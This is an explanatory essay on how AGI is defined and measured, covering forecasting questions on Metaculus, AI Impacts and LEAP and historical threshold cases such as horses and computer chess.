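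The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within each domain, GPT-5's auditory score falls from 60 to nearly zero, because the model fails at rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. Its reasoning score falls from 70 to 19, or to 5 if the narrower abilities count equally. Fourati concludes that even 24 per cent is optimistic. But a long enough list of narrow abilities will include a zero for almost anyone. A deaf adult could score zero in the auditory domain. Her overall score would then be at most 90 by the average and zero by the geometric mean, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

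Fourati also notes that the coherence scores are close to the models' results on some hard reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on one test, and GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on another. The similarity is weak support, since percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

Still, the objection is right about work that needs several abilities together. An assistant who reasons perfectly but forgets every instruction overnight is less than 90 per cent as useful as a good one. The average makes more sense for separate tasks, where failing at one doesn't affect the others.

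The choice between these means also affects how sudden progress looks. Fourati imagines a GPT-6 that scores 30 per cent for memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. The average would rise from 57 to 60, but the geometric mean, without an artificial floor, would jump from 0 to 54. The geometric mean would therefore make a modest gain in one ability look like a breakthrough in general intelligence.

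### Chollet's search for easy tasks

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, has proposed that AGI is here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. His test doesn't use weights or a fixed list of abilities.

The rule fits his view of intelligence as the ability to learn. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, adopts his definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows, how much experience it has had and how unfamiliar the tasks are. By this definition, an AGI learns as efficiently as humans do. It has to cope with problems its developers did not foresee, so a high score from heavy practice on similar problems is little evidence of AGI. ARC Prize designs its benchmarks to expose the remaining gap between people and machines.

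Chollet's rule in effect takes an AI's minimum score over an endless list of tasks. If there is one task that most people find easy and the best AI can't do, AGI hasn't arrived, however many theorems the AI has proved. But the rule only covers tasks that are easy for ordinary people, so a system could satisfy it without matching a good lawyer or surgeon.

Under Chollet's rule, AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to devise tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. The rule's great advantage is that developers can't train a system to pass a list of tasks that doesn't exist yet. Its drawback is that nobody can observe the moment when devising such tasks becomes impossible. If designers have found none for six months, there may be none left, or the designers may have run out of ideas. Passing any particular test doesn't settle the matter either. AGI Society notes that GPT-6 Astra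 achieved a near-perfect score on ARC Prize's latest benchmark in one of two set-ups, but that ARC Prize itself warns against treating such a score as proof of AGI. People could agree that the rule had been satisfied only after a long and fruitless search, so it would give AGI an approximate date in hindsight, even if the decisive ability had appeared suddenly.

### A profile in place of a total

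*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues), divides cognition into ten faculties and avoids a single total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows and noticing one's mistakes) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight.

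For each faculty, testers would give a system a wide range of tasks that developers had not seen and an independent party had checked. A large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, otherwise representative of the population, would do the same tasks under the same conditions. This is a lower standard than the expert levels of DeepMind's earlier ladder. The testers would then report the percentage of these adults whom the system outperforms in each faculty.

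Burnell and colleagues don't say which profile would amount to AGI, but they do say that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence, which is close to the minimum rule. One of their illustrations is a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties, which few people do. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Psychologists find that abilities tend to go together, which raises the share. It would be one person in eleven if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties. By the same arithmetic, most people would score higher in at least one faculty than a system exactly at the median in all ten.

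The framework is a plan for measurement, and all its profiles are of hypothetical systems. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the announcement that accompanied the framework, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in evaluation, which are learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Without good tests for these, a claim of human-level performance across the board would lack evidence for half of the faculties.

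Testers also have to decide what counts as one system. Burnell and colleagues favour testing a model together with its built-in tools, since that is how people use it. They accept that this complicates the results, because a system that looks up a historical date demonstrates search rather than memory. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter and regard search as a way of covering up poor memory. A model with a good automatic notebook might pass a memory test under the first approach and fail it under the second. Wherever testers draw the boundary, the abilities have to belong to the same system. AGI Society makes this point about OpenAI's proposed solution to a famous problem in fluid mechanics. OpenAI credits the solution to an unreleased model more capable than Astra, so even a correct proof would not be evidence of what Astra can do alone.

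### Which abilities belong on the board

Of all the abilities, learning on the job has the strongest claim to be required. A new bookkeeper who is told that a client wants invoices in euros will remember it, and after a year she will know hundreds of such things that nobody has written down. Both lists of ten include this ability, and Chollet considers it the core of intelligence. Even a new version of a model won't know about the client's euros unless someone has put that fact into its training or its notes, so broad knowledge and releases every few months could reduce the need for such learning but not remove it. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or within a single context, and think that a truly adaptable one would have to retain new skills over time.

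Social judgement matters in a great deal of work, from nursing to managing a team, but it is hard to score. There is often no single right answer to how blunt a manager should be, and the answer may differ between Osaka and New York. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills, such as recognising emotions in faces and working out what someone else believes, over several domains. GPT-5 earned full marks for working out beliefs, but the questions, such as whether a shopper would know that a sealed can of crisps had gone mouldy, are much simpler than handling a resentful employee. DeepMind's list is broader and covers cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. Burnell and colleagues note that the last two may be harmful, and they separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. A model might correctly predict that a remark will hurt and still make it, which would be a fault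 in its conduct rather than a gap in its ability. Social judgement should count towards human-level performance across the board, but for now a high score for it should carry less weight than a high score for mathematics.

People disagree most about whether to count physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. A paralyzed person, for example, is no less intelligent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues make physical tasks optional in their ladder but still accept that physical abilities make a system more general. DeepMind's framework lists control of a body or robot under generation but doesn't cover touch and smell in detail.

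On the other side, cooking in a stranger's kitchen requires a person to recognise unfamiliar objects, predict how they will behave and recover from mistakes. These skills depend partly on intelligence, and a written exam would miss many of them. They are also easy for ordinary people, so a strict reading of Chollet's rule would include them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that AI has overtaken experts on some tests, including graduate-level science questions, but that people still do better than robots at household tasks. If chores count, AGI may not arrive until robots improve, long after machines have matched people at desk work.

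Whether physical tasks should count depends on what the definition is for. HLMI and the full automation of labour concern whether machines can replace human workers, many of whom use their hands, so physical tasks have to be included. A definition of general intelligence can leave out strength and dexterity, but it should keep the understanding of the physical world that a cook or a plumber relies on. Testers could examine that understanding separately by having a system direct a person through cooking a meal and checking the result.

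## How forecasters turn the threshold into a question that can be settled

Anyone who writes a forecasting question about AGI has to specify which people the machine must match, on which tasks and at what cost, and who will decide whether it has done so. Two widely quoted questions are on Metaculus, a website where anybody can enter a prediction. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) sets the lower bar, and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) sets the higher one. Two more questions come from a series of surveys that began in 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest round. Some of the researchers in these surveys give dates for HLMI, and others for the full automation of labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports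 the views of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

| Question | Bar | Who decides | Latest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | One system passes four tests chosen in 2020 | Developers or a public demonstration; three people vote if there is a dispute | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, builds a model car, and does well on exam questions and programming problems | The same | October 2032 |
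| HLMI | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Nobody | 2042 |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply | Nobody | 2098 |
| AGI on LEAP's definition | A system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | A majority of the panel | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |

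The first two dates come from the website's list of questions as it stood in late July 2026. The survey dates come from answers given in December 2024, and the LEAP dates from answers given in April and May 2026. The earliest and latest medians are 70 years apart. Of those years, 56 separate two groups of researchers in the same survey who received different questions, so the gap is not mainly a disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

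### Two sets of tests

The easier question originally had a grander title. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* was supposed to date AGI itself, and the site only later renamed the target "weakly general AI". The original text requires "a single unified software system" that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

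- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for programs that converse in text;
- score at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "the jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", where the reader has to work out what "it" means;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
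- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

"Unified" means that the system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. A bundle of specialised programs, one for each test, doesn't qualify.

Several of these tests are now out of date. The Loebner competition last took place in 2019, so somebody would have to recreate its rules. The SAT bar was 600 out of 800 in 2016, far below the level of a system that wins gold medals at mathematics olympiads. The limit on training data could still disqualify such a system, because frontier models learn from a large part of the public web, where past SAT papers are easy to find. A developer would have to show that the training data included fewer than ten of them, and no laboratory has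 an obvious commercial reason to do that.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a more interesting test because it requires learning. A player must explore for long stretches without scoring, so a program that learns from its score gets little guidance. But somebody still has to connect a frontier model to a 1980s game and pay for the hours of play. One bettor commenting on Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave the game and the "unified system" rule as reasons for betting against. When that market opened, forecasters expected weakly general AI on 18 October 2025, but the question was still open the following summer.

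In August 2025, the Metaculus median was 19 April 2027, with a quarter of the probability before 9 January 2026 and a quarter after 5 June 2030. By late July 2026, the median had moved sixteen months later, to 23 August 2028. Most of this shift may reflect the passage of time rather than growing pessimism. Each month without a resolution rules out some early dates, which moves the median later. If forecasters had kept their 2025 probabilities and only ruled out the months that had passed, the new median would be in 2029, by a rough interpolation. The actual median is earlier, so forecasters may have become slightly more optimistic.

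The rules for settling the question also allow weakly general AI to be dated to a day when nobody had noticed its arrival. A developer can settle the question with a credible statement that an existing system meets the criteria, without running the tests in public. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The official date is the first day on which anyone publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the vote comes much later. For example, if a laboratory announces a model in March and describes what it can do, and a hobbyist gets it through all 24 rooms in November, the judges could decide in December that weakly general AI had arrived in March.

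The harder question does not require the tests to be easy for a typical graduate, only that at least some humans can do each of them. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a play-money market that copies the criteria, describes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to expose the machine and participants can exchange text, images and audio. The system must also assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from the instructions, average at least 90 per cent on a large collection of exam questions with no subject below 75 per cent, and solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

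The exam and programming requirements were demanding in 2021 but are now much easier than what frontier models do routinely. A system that knows the right answers could still fail the rule about the weakest subject, because enough mistakes in one subject's answer key would bring its score below 75 per cent. The model car is a greater obstacle. It makes the date depend on robotics, and a laboratory that sells a language model gains little by teaching a robot to assemble one. The question could therefore stay open for years after machines have matched people at office work.

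Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the opposite worry, that a rigid model could pass all the tests without being able to develop any truly new ability. The market gave a 76 per cent chance that its creator would eventually judge the Metaculus question too weak, but with only seven traders, that figure is weak evidence. The worry is still reasonable, because any fixed list of tests leaves something out.

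Dates from two groups may not be directly comparable even when both use the same criteria. The market that copies the harder question gave an expected year of 2036, while the median on Metaculus in August 2025 was July 2032. Both figures could come from the same beliefs. An expected year is an average over all possible years, so a modest chance of a very late arrival makes it later, but the median doesn't depend on how late the late dates are.

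The forecasting group Samotsvety chose a single hard test in January 2023. A system would count as AGI if it could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5 per cent who could consult experts on various topics. The judges can invent new questions on the day, so the test does not go out of date as a fixed list of tasks can. But it takes a lot of organisation, and it would be hard to keep the human side at the same standard once the experts rely on AI.

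### Two survey questions, 56 years apart

AI Impacts has no procedure for declaring that HLMI has arrived, because it collects opinions and doesn't score them. The wording of its questions still matters, because it shapes what respondents imagine. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being acceptable as a member of a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A country could therefore have HLMI while every office in it still ran on human labour. The questions have hardly changed over the years, according to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so it is fair to compare one round with the next.

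| Year of survey | Median for HLMI | Median for full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap is strange because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a nurse, a judge or a roofer does. Full automation of labour should then be possible no later than HLMI, but survey respondents expect it half a century or more afterwards.

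The low end of the forecasts shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that researchers gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and full automation the same chance by 2037. That gap is ten years, compared with 69 years at the median. The two groups differed somewhat about how soon a breakthrough might come, but far more about how long things could take without one.

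*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum post on the results, points out that some participants were asked the HLMI question and others the one about labour, so this result could have arisen without anyone contradicting themselves. But the survey assigned its questions at random, and the same gap has appeared in round after round, so chance differences between the groups are a poor explanation.

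Sarma and colleagues suggest a simple explanation, that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. If so, the researchers surveyed would be allowing for decades of regulation and slow adoption by firms. But the survey's definition doesn't support this, because it counts an occupation as soon as machines could carry it out, whether or not anyone has bought them. Some respondents may still have assumed that deployment was required, because "full automation of labour" sounds like a description of an economy without workers.

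The words "occupation" and "task" may also bring different things to mind. An AI researcher who reads "every task" may think of a long list of exercises like the benchmarks she works with. If she reads "every occupation", she may think of a midwife or a primary-school teacher, and of all the work they do that nobody has turned into a benchmark. This is a guess, but it fits what the survey's authors have said. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi quotes them as saying that they don't know what causes the gap and that it may be a framing effect, in which two descriptions of the same event draw different answers. Under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions", he treats the gap as a serious problem for the results. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest round of the survey, notes that the authors still find the size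 of the gap unclear, and that differences in definition and wording may explain part of it.

If the gap is a framing effect, neither median should be quoted alone. Tom Adamczewski took this view in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis that combines the answers about tasks with those about occupations. The combined forecast gives a 20 per cent chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that the true date lies outside that range. Adamczewski recommends reporting the range instead of a median year. It is too wide to be of much use to anyone planning for AGI, but it represents the researchers' beliefs more fairly than "2047".

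The way the question is asked adds more uncertainty. Half of the respondents estimate the probability that a milestone will have been reached by certain years, and the other half estimate the years by which that probability will reach certain levels. AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's few answers, averages the curves, and takes the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. The published median therefore depends on the fitted curves and is not simply the middle answer. A date as distant as 2116 can depend heavily on the shape of the curve beyond the years that a respondent considered.

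The sample has weaknesses too. For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the authors think researchers at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at such venues. These are the researchers closest to the newest systems. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

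Still, the HLMI forecasts have clearly moved earlier. The median was 2061 in 2016 and barely moved in 2022, then came forward by twelve years in 2023 and by another five in 2024. Since the question's wording stayed almost the same, researchers' expectations probably did change, even if the predicted dates are unreliable.

### A vote by the LEAP panel

LEAP specifies the threshold for AGI, and who decides whether it has been met, more explicitly than AI Impacts does. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys meant to map what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public believe about AI. In the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's members would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They also gave the year in which they expected this to happen, if it happened at all.

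For this purpose, an AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, in all sectors, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks that such a professional does. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The definition combines two of the rules for dealing with jaggedness. A system may fail at up to a tenth of the tasks within an occupation, but it must meet that standard in every occupation, so a single profession can delay AGI. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and engineers but surpassed only the average psychotherapist would not qualify.

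LEAP's definition fixes the human standard at 2025 performance. This sensibly avoids comparing AI with AI-assisted professionals, but people in 2050 would need to know how good the best tenth of insurance underwriters were in 2025. The cost limit is much looser than HLMI's. A system that does a surveyor's desk work for three times her salary could count as AGI, but an employer would have no financial reason to replace her with it.

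A footnote in the institute's post sets a different threshold, the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in a field may be far ahead of the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of all tasks is a looser requirement than 90 per cent in every occupation. The post gives the longer definition when it describes the question, so the forecast dates are best read against that definition rather than the footnote's.

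The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that the panel will agree before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year for agreement is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

These dates assume that the panel eventually agrees. If we allow for the chance that it never does by multiplying the experts' figures, the probability is about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The overall probability would then reach one half in the late 2050s, so "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is too strong a summary. Multiplying medians from separate answers is not strictly valid, but it shows the size of the correction.

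The panelists are predicting a vote, which adds a further complication. Someone who believes that machines will meet the definition in 2040, but that her colleagues will take five years to admit it, should answer 2045. Nobody will have compared a machine with the best tenth of professionals in every occupation, so the voters will have to rely on partial evidence and general impressions. If LEAP still exists in 2065, most of its members will be people who aren't on it now.

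An earlier LEAP question shows how easily people can mistake a forecast about votes for the probability of an outcome. Panelists read several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one of "rapid" progress, and predicted what share of the panel would choose each as the closest match. The average expert expected 23 per cent to choose the rapid scenario. The institute at first reported this as a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected, and a user called titotal published a full analysis of the error.

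The two quantities can differ widely. Suppose every expert is certain that exactly 23 of 100 panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The expected share is 23 per cent, but the chance of a majority is zero. Suppose instead the experts see a 45 per cent chance that 51 panelists will choose it and a 55 per cent chance that none will. The expected share is still about 23 per cent, but the chance of a majority is 45 per cent. In general, an expected share of 23 per cent is compatible with any probability of a majority from zero to just under 46 per cent.

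The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report and the forum post. According to the corrected text, the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panelists will say that AI in 2030 most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The 2026 AGI question avoids the problem by asking directly for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. The corrected wording still has another weakness, because the scenario that most closely resembles 2030 may not resemble it very well.

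The same survey also asked questions that can be settled without a vote. Panelists predicted when a model would first complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours, succeeding 80 per cent of the time. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Panelists also predicted the longest 80 per cent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

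Most of the progress that experts had expected over about eight months happened in under three weeks, so they may be too cautious about AGI as well. But one model's result on software tasks can't settle that, particularly when the LEAP definition requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation. Measured quantities make good forecasting questions because the answer arrives soon and is hard to dispute, but they are usually narrower than what people want to know.

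### How a question can give the wrong answer

Votes, economic measures and sets of tests fail in different ways. A system can pass a set of tests and still lack something important, or the tests can remain unpassed because nobody runs them. The second problem gets worse as the tests age, because developers stop reporting results on a benchmark once it is too easy to be interesting, and a question that depends on it may then stay open.

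A vote can take account of things nobody foresaw when the question was written, but the result depends on who votes. The 2022 tournament question that depended on Nick Bostrom's verdict alone is the extreme case. A larger panel reduces the influence of any one person, though its members may share blind spots. One commenter on the "weak AGI" market refused to bet because the "industry experts" who were supposed to confirm the result "are biased". An announcement that AGI has arrived may benefit people who work for an AI company and embarrass well-known sceptics.

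Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll that gives some idea of how experts would vote now. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3 per cent thought that AGI already existed, while 52.4 per cent thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Since they all had the same public evidence, some of them must have applied the definition or judged the systems very differently, and a count of votes can't show which.

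Economic measures depend less on opinion, but they can register AGI years after it arrives. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2034. He calls the time between that point and AI actually doing half of such jobs the "diffusion gap". He thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the gap will be shorter than three years and a 50 per cent chance that it will be shorter than ten. For comparison, he estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. A question about the number of jobs that AI does could therefore resolve in the 2040s even if AGI, as Alexander defines it, arrived in 2034.

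Profit is also a poor guide to when machines match people, although the $100 billion profit test reported in the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft may have been useful for dividing income between the two companies. Large technology companies already earn that much in a year from phones, software and advertising, so a narrow but very popular AI product might do the same. Conversely, if several companies built systems that could do almost any job, competition might drive the price so low that none of them made much profit. When the test is part of a contract, the parties also gain or lose depending on the result, which gives them a reason to dispute it.

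LEAP's definition borrows from all three approaches, with a list of conditions, a limit on cost and a vote. This protects against some absurd results, such as an AGI that costs a million dollars an hour, but it's still uncertain where the voters will set the threshold.

### One date for a gradual change

A yes-or-no question produces a single date, whether the change is sudden or gradual. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3 per cent of researchers thought that AGI already existed, another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years. If each researcher turns out to be right by their own standard, the share who say that AGI exists will rise from 22 per cent now to 47 per cent in two years and 66 per cent in five. A forecasting site that polled them every month and waited for a majority would announce the arrival of AGI on a particular day between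 late 2028 and late 2031, though perhaps only one of the 103 researchers would have changed their mind that month.

The result would be correct under the rules, but the headline would probably read as though something had happened that day. The same can happen with a set of tests. A system that has passed three of the four requirements for weakly general AI and explored 23 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* needs to explore only one more room to meet the fourth.

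A graded question preserves more of the information. In its first and eighth surveys, LEAP used the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists divided their probability among the levels that AI might reach by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on average put 35 per cent on level 8, 24 per cent on level 9 and 11 per cent on level 10. With this scale, nobody has to decide on which day AI becomes as important as electricity. But the levels are vague, so two people who agree about the future may still choose different numbers.

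Forecasters can also divide the change into smaller milestones, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers did with concrete tasks. The combined forecasts gave at least a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch, or write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new one. Such tasks are much easier to check than HLMI, although none amounts to human-level performance across the board.

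The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses a series of broader milestones. One is an automated coder, which could take over all the coding in a company's AGI project. Because it is a specialist, it could arrive while machines were still poor at many other kinds of work. A later milestone, a top-expert-dominating AI, would be at least as good as the best human experts at practically every cognitive task. That is close to the composite of the best specialists in every field, and well above an ordinary professional.

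Each milestone has a single date, and the interval between the dates shows how abrupt a forecaster expects the change to be. Two forecasters may agree that an automated coder will arrive in 2030, but one may expect a top-expert-dominating AI six months later and the other not until 2040. A question about the automated coder alone would not reveal this disagreement.

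## Why steady progress can look like a jump on a single task

A machine can go from hardly ever succeeding at a particular job to nearly always succeeding while its skill improves at a steady pace. People usually care about whether it can do the job, so two milestones can fall close together without a burst of progress. This is the threshold argument, and someone who accepts it can expect AGI to arrive suddenly even if AI progress is steady.

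Suppose a machine's skill rises steadily, and it is useful for a task only once its skill passes some bar. Its usefulness then changes abruptly only if it gets from well below the bar to well above it quickly, a condition people often leave out. Let w be the gap in skill between a machine that succeeds one time in ten and one that succeeds nine times in ten, and let v be the skill gained each year. The change then takes w/v years. Steady progress means only that v is roughly constant, so w/v could be three months or thirty years.

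People who make this argument often point to software. They say that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was a somewhat useful coding assistant in February 2025, and that nine months later Claude Opus 4.5 could take over much of a programmer's work, even though it was an ordinary successor to earlier models. Their historical examples, horses and chess, are easier to check because good records exist for both.

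### Engines and horses

In his account of how engines replaced horses, Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, says that 90 per cent of US horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The farm census figures in USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products* show a slower decline.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms (millions) | Average yearly loss since the previous count (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | |
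| 1930 | 18.9 | 0.62 |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 0.50 |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 0.63 |
| 1959 | 3.0 | 0.49 |

The number of horses and mules on farms fell by 60 per cent between 1930 and 1950. It fell by nearly 90 per cent between 1920 and 1959, and in absolute numbers that decline was close to a straight line. For horses alone, the decline began even earlier. *Less Horses*, a newspaper item on the count at the start of 1944, reported that the number of farm horses had by then fallen for 29 years in a row, from 21.4 million to 9.3 million.

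In percentage terms, the decline does speed up. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports a fall of 44 per cent from 1920 to 1940, 46 per cent from 1940 to 1950, and 57 per cent from 1950 to 1958. But losing the same number of animals each year removes a growing share of a shrinking herd, so the rising percentages aren't evidence that farmers suddenly changed their minds.

The decline took so long partly because tractors became worth buying at different times on different farms. Csorba cites a 1943 study from the American South which found that tractors cut the running costs of some operations by up to half compared with mules. Yet a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually couldn't afford a tractor and its implements unless he also did paid work for his neighbours. In 1954, 17 per cent of farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. The point at which a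 tractor was worth buying also changed over time, so nobody could have dated the switch from engine quality alone. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that tractors kept improving between 1910 and 1960, but that horses, which needed more labour, became relatively unprofitable only when wages rose.

Still, the example supports a weaker version of the threshold argument. The number of horses and mules on American farms rose almost sixfold between 1840 and 1920, while engines were improving, and collapsed only afterward.

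### Computers and chess players

Jones's second example is chess, where computers gained about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. In 2000, he says, a grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90 per cent.

Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a player is d points ahead, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

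E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An expected score of 90 per cent requires a lead of 382 Elo points, and 10 per cent corresponds to a deficit of the same size. Moving between them is a swing of 764 points, which would take about 15 years at Jones's rate of 50 points a year, rather than the ten years he gives.

The history doesn't fit either. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by playing them against one another, and in 2000 it calibrated its list with games against people. The table uses the Elo formula to compare the best program on the list with a strong grandmaster rated 2600.

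| Year | Best program's rating | Grandmaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1631 | 99.6% |
| 1992 | 2174 | 92% |
| 1996 | 2337 | 82% |
| 2000 | 2607 | 49% |
| 2004 | 2800 | 24% |
| 2008 | 3238 | 2% |

In 2000 the two were about level. The grandmaster's expected score fell from 90 to 10 per cent between roughly 1993 and 2008. Games between programs may not predict results against humans very precisely, but the table fits well with a 2002 match in which the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz.

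Chess supports the premise of steady progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 worth ten or more years of previous progress. The largest was worth four years and came in 2008, when the program Deep Rybka 3 joined the list and the association moved some programs to faster computers. So no large jump shortened or lengthened w/v in chess, which was about 15 years for one grandmaster.

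### From beginner to champion

Computers took much longer to cross the whole range of human skill at chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that they needed about 49 years to get from a beginner's rating of around 800, in 1957, to a rating above any human's, in 2006. The 1957 date is shaky because it comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. The 2006 date is also debatable because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, though winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. Even with 1997 as the end date, the crossing took about 40 years.

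*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner to champion at the board game Go, from some time before 1987 to 2017. According to AI Impacts (2020), computers took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at classifying images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because untrained to trained is a narrower range than beginner to champion.

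These studies are evidence against the idea that machines pass through the human range almost as soon as they enter it. They are weaker evidence about how suddenly machines reach any particular level within that range, because an average over decades can hide rapid progress at the end. In October 2017, a new version of the Go program AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player in May. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 363 points, which chess computers would have needed seven years to gain. The few tasks studied also have clear rules and long records, which most jobs lack. In those jobs, steady progress at the bottom of the range may go unnoticed if employers only want experts.

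### A hundred steps in a row

A machine's success rate on a long task can rise sharply even if the machine improves slowly at each step. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a single failed step ruins it, and the machine gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on the other steps. Its chance of completing the task is p^100.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
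| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

When per-step success rises from 95 to 99.9 per cent, the machine goes from useless to fairly dependable. The rise is less than five percentage points, but it means cutting errors from one in 20 steps to one in 1,000. That is a large improvement, so the example supports the threshold argument less strongly than it seems to.

How long this takes depends on how fast the error rate falls. For the machine to go from completing 10 per cent of these tasks to 90 per cent, its error rate per step has to fall from about 2.3 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which is between four and five halvings. That takes over four years if the error rate halves every year, and about a year and a half if it halves every four months.

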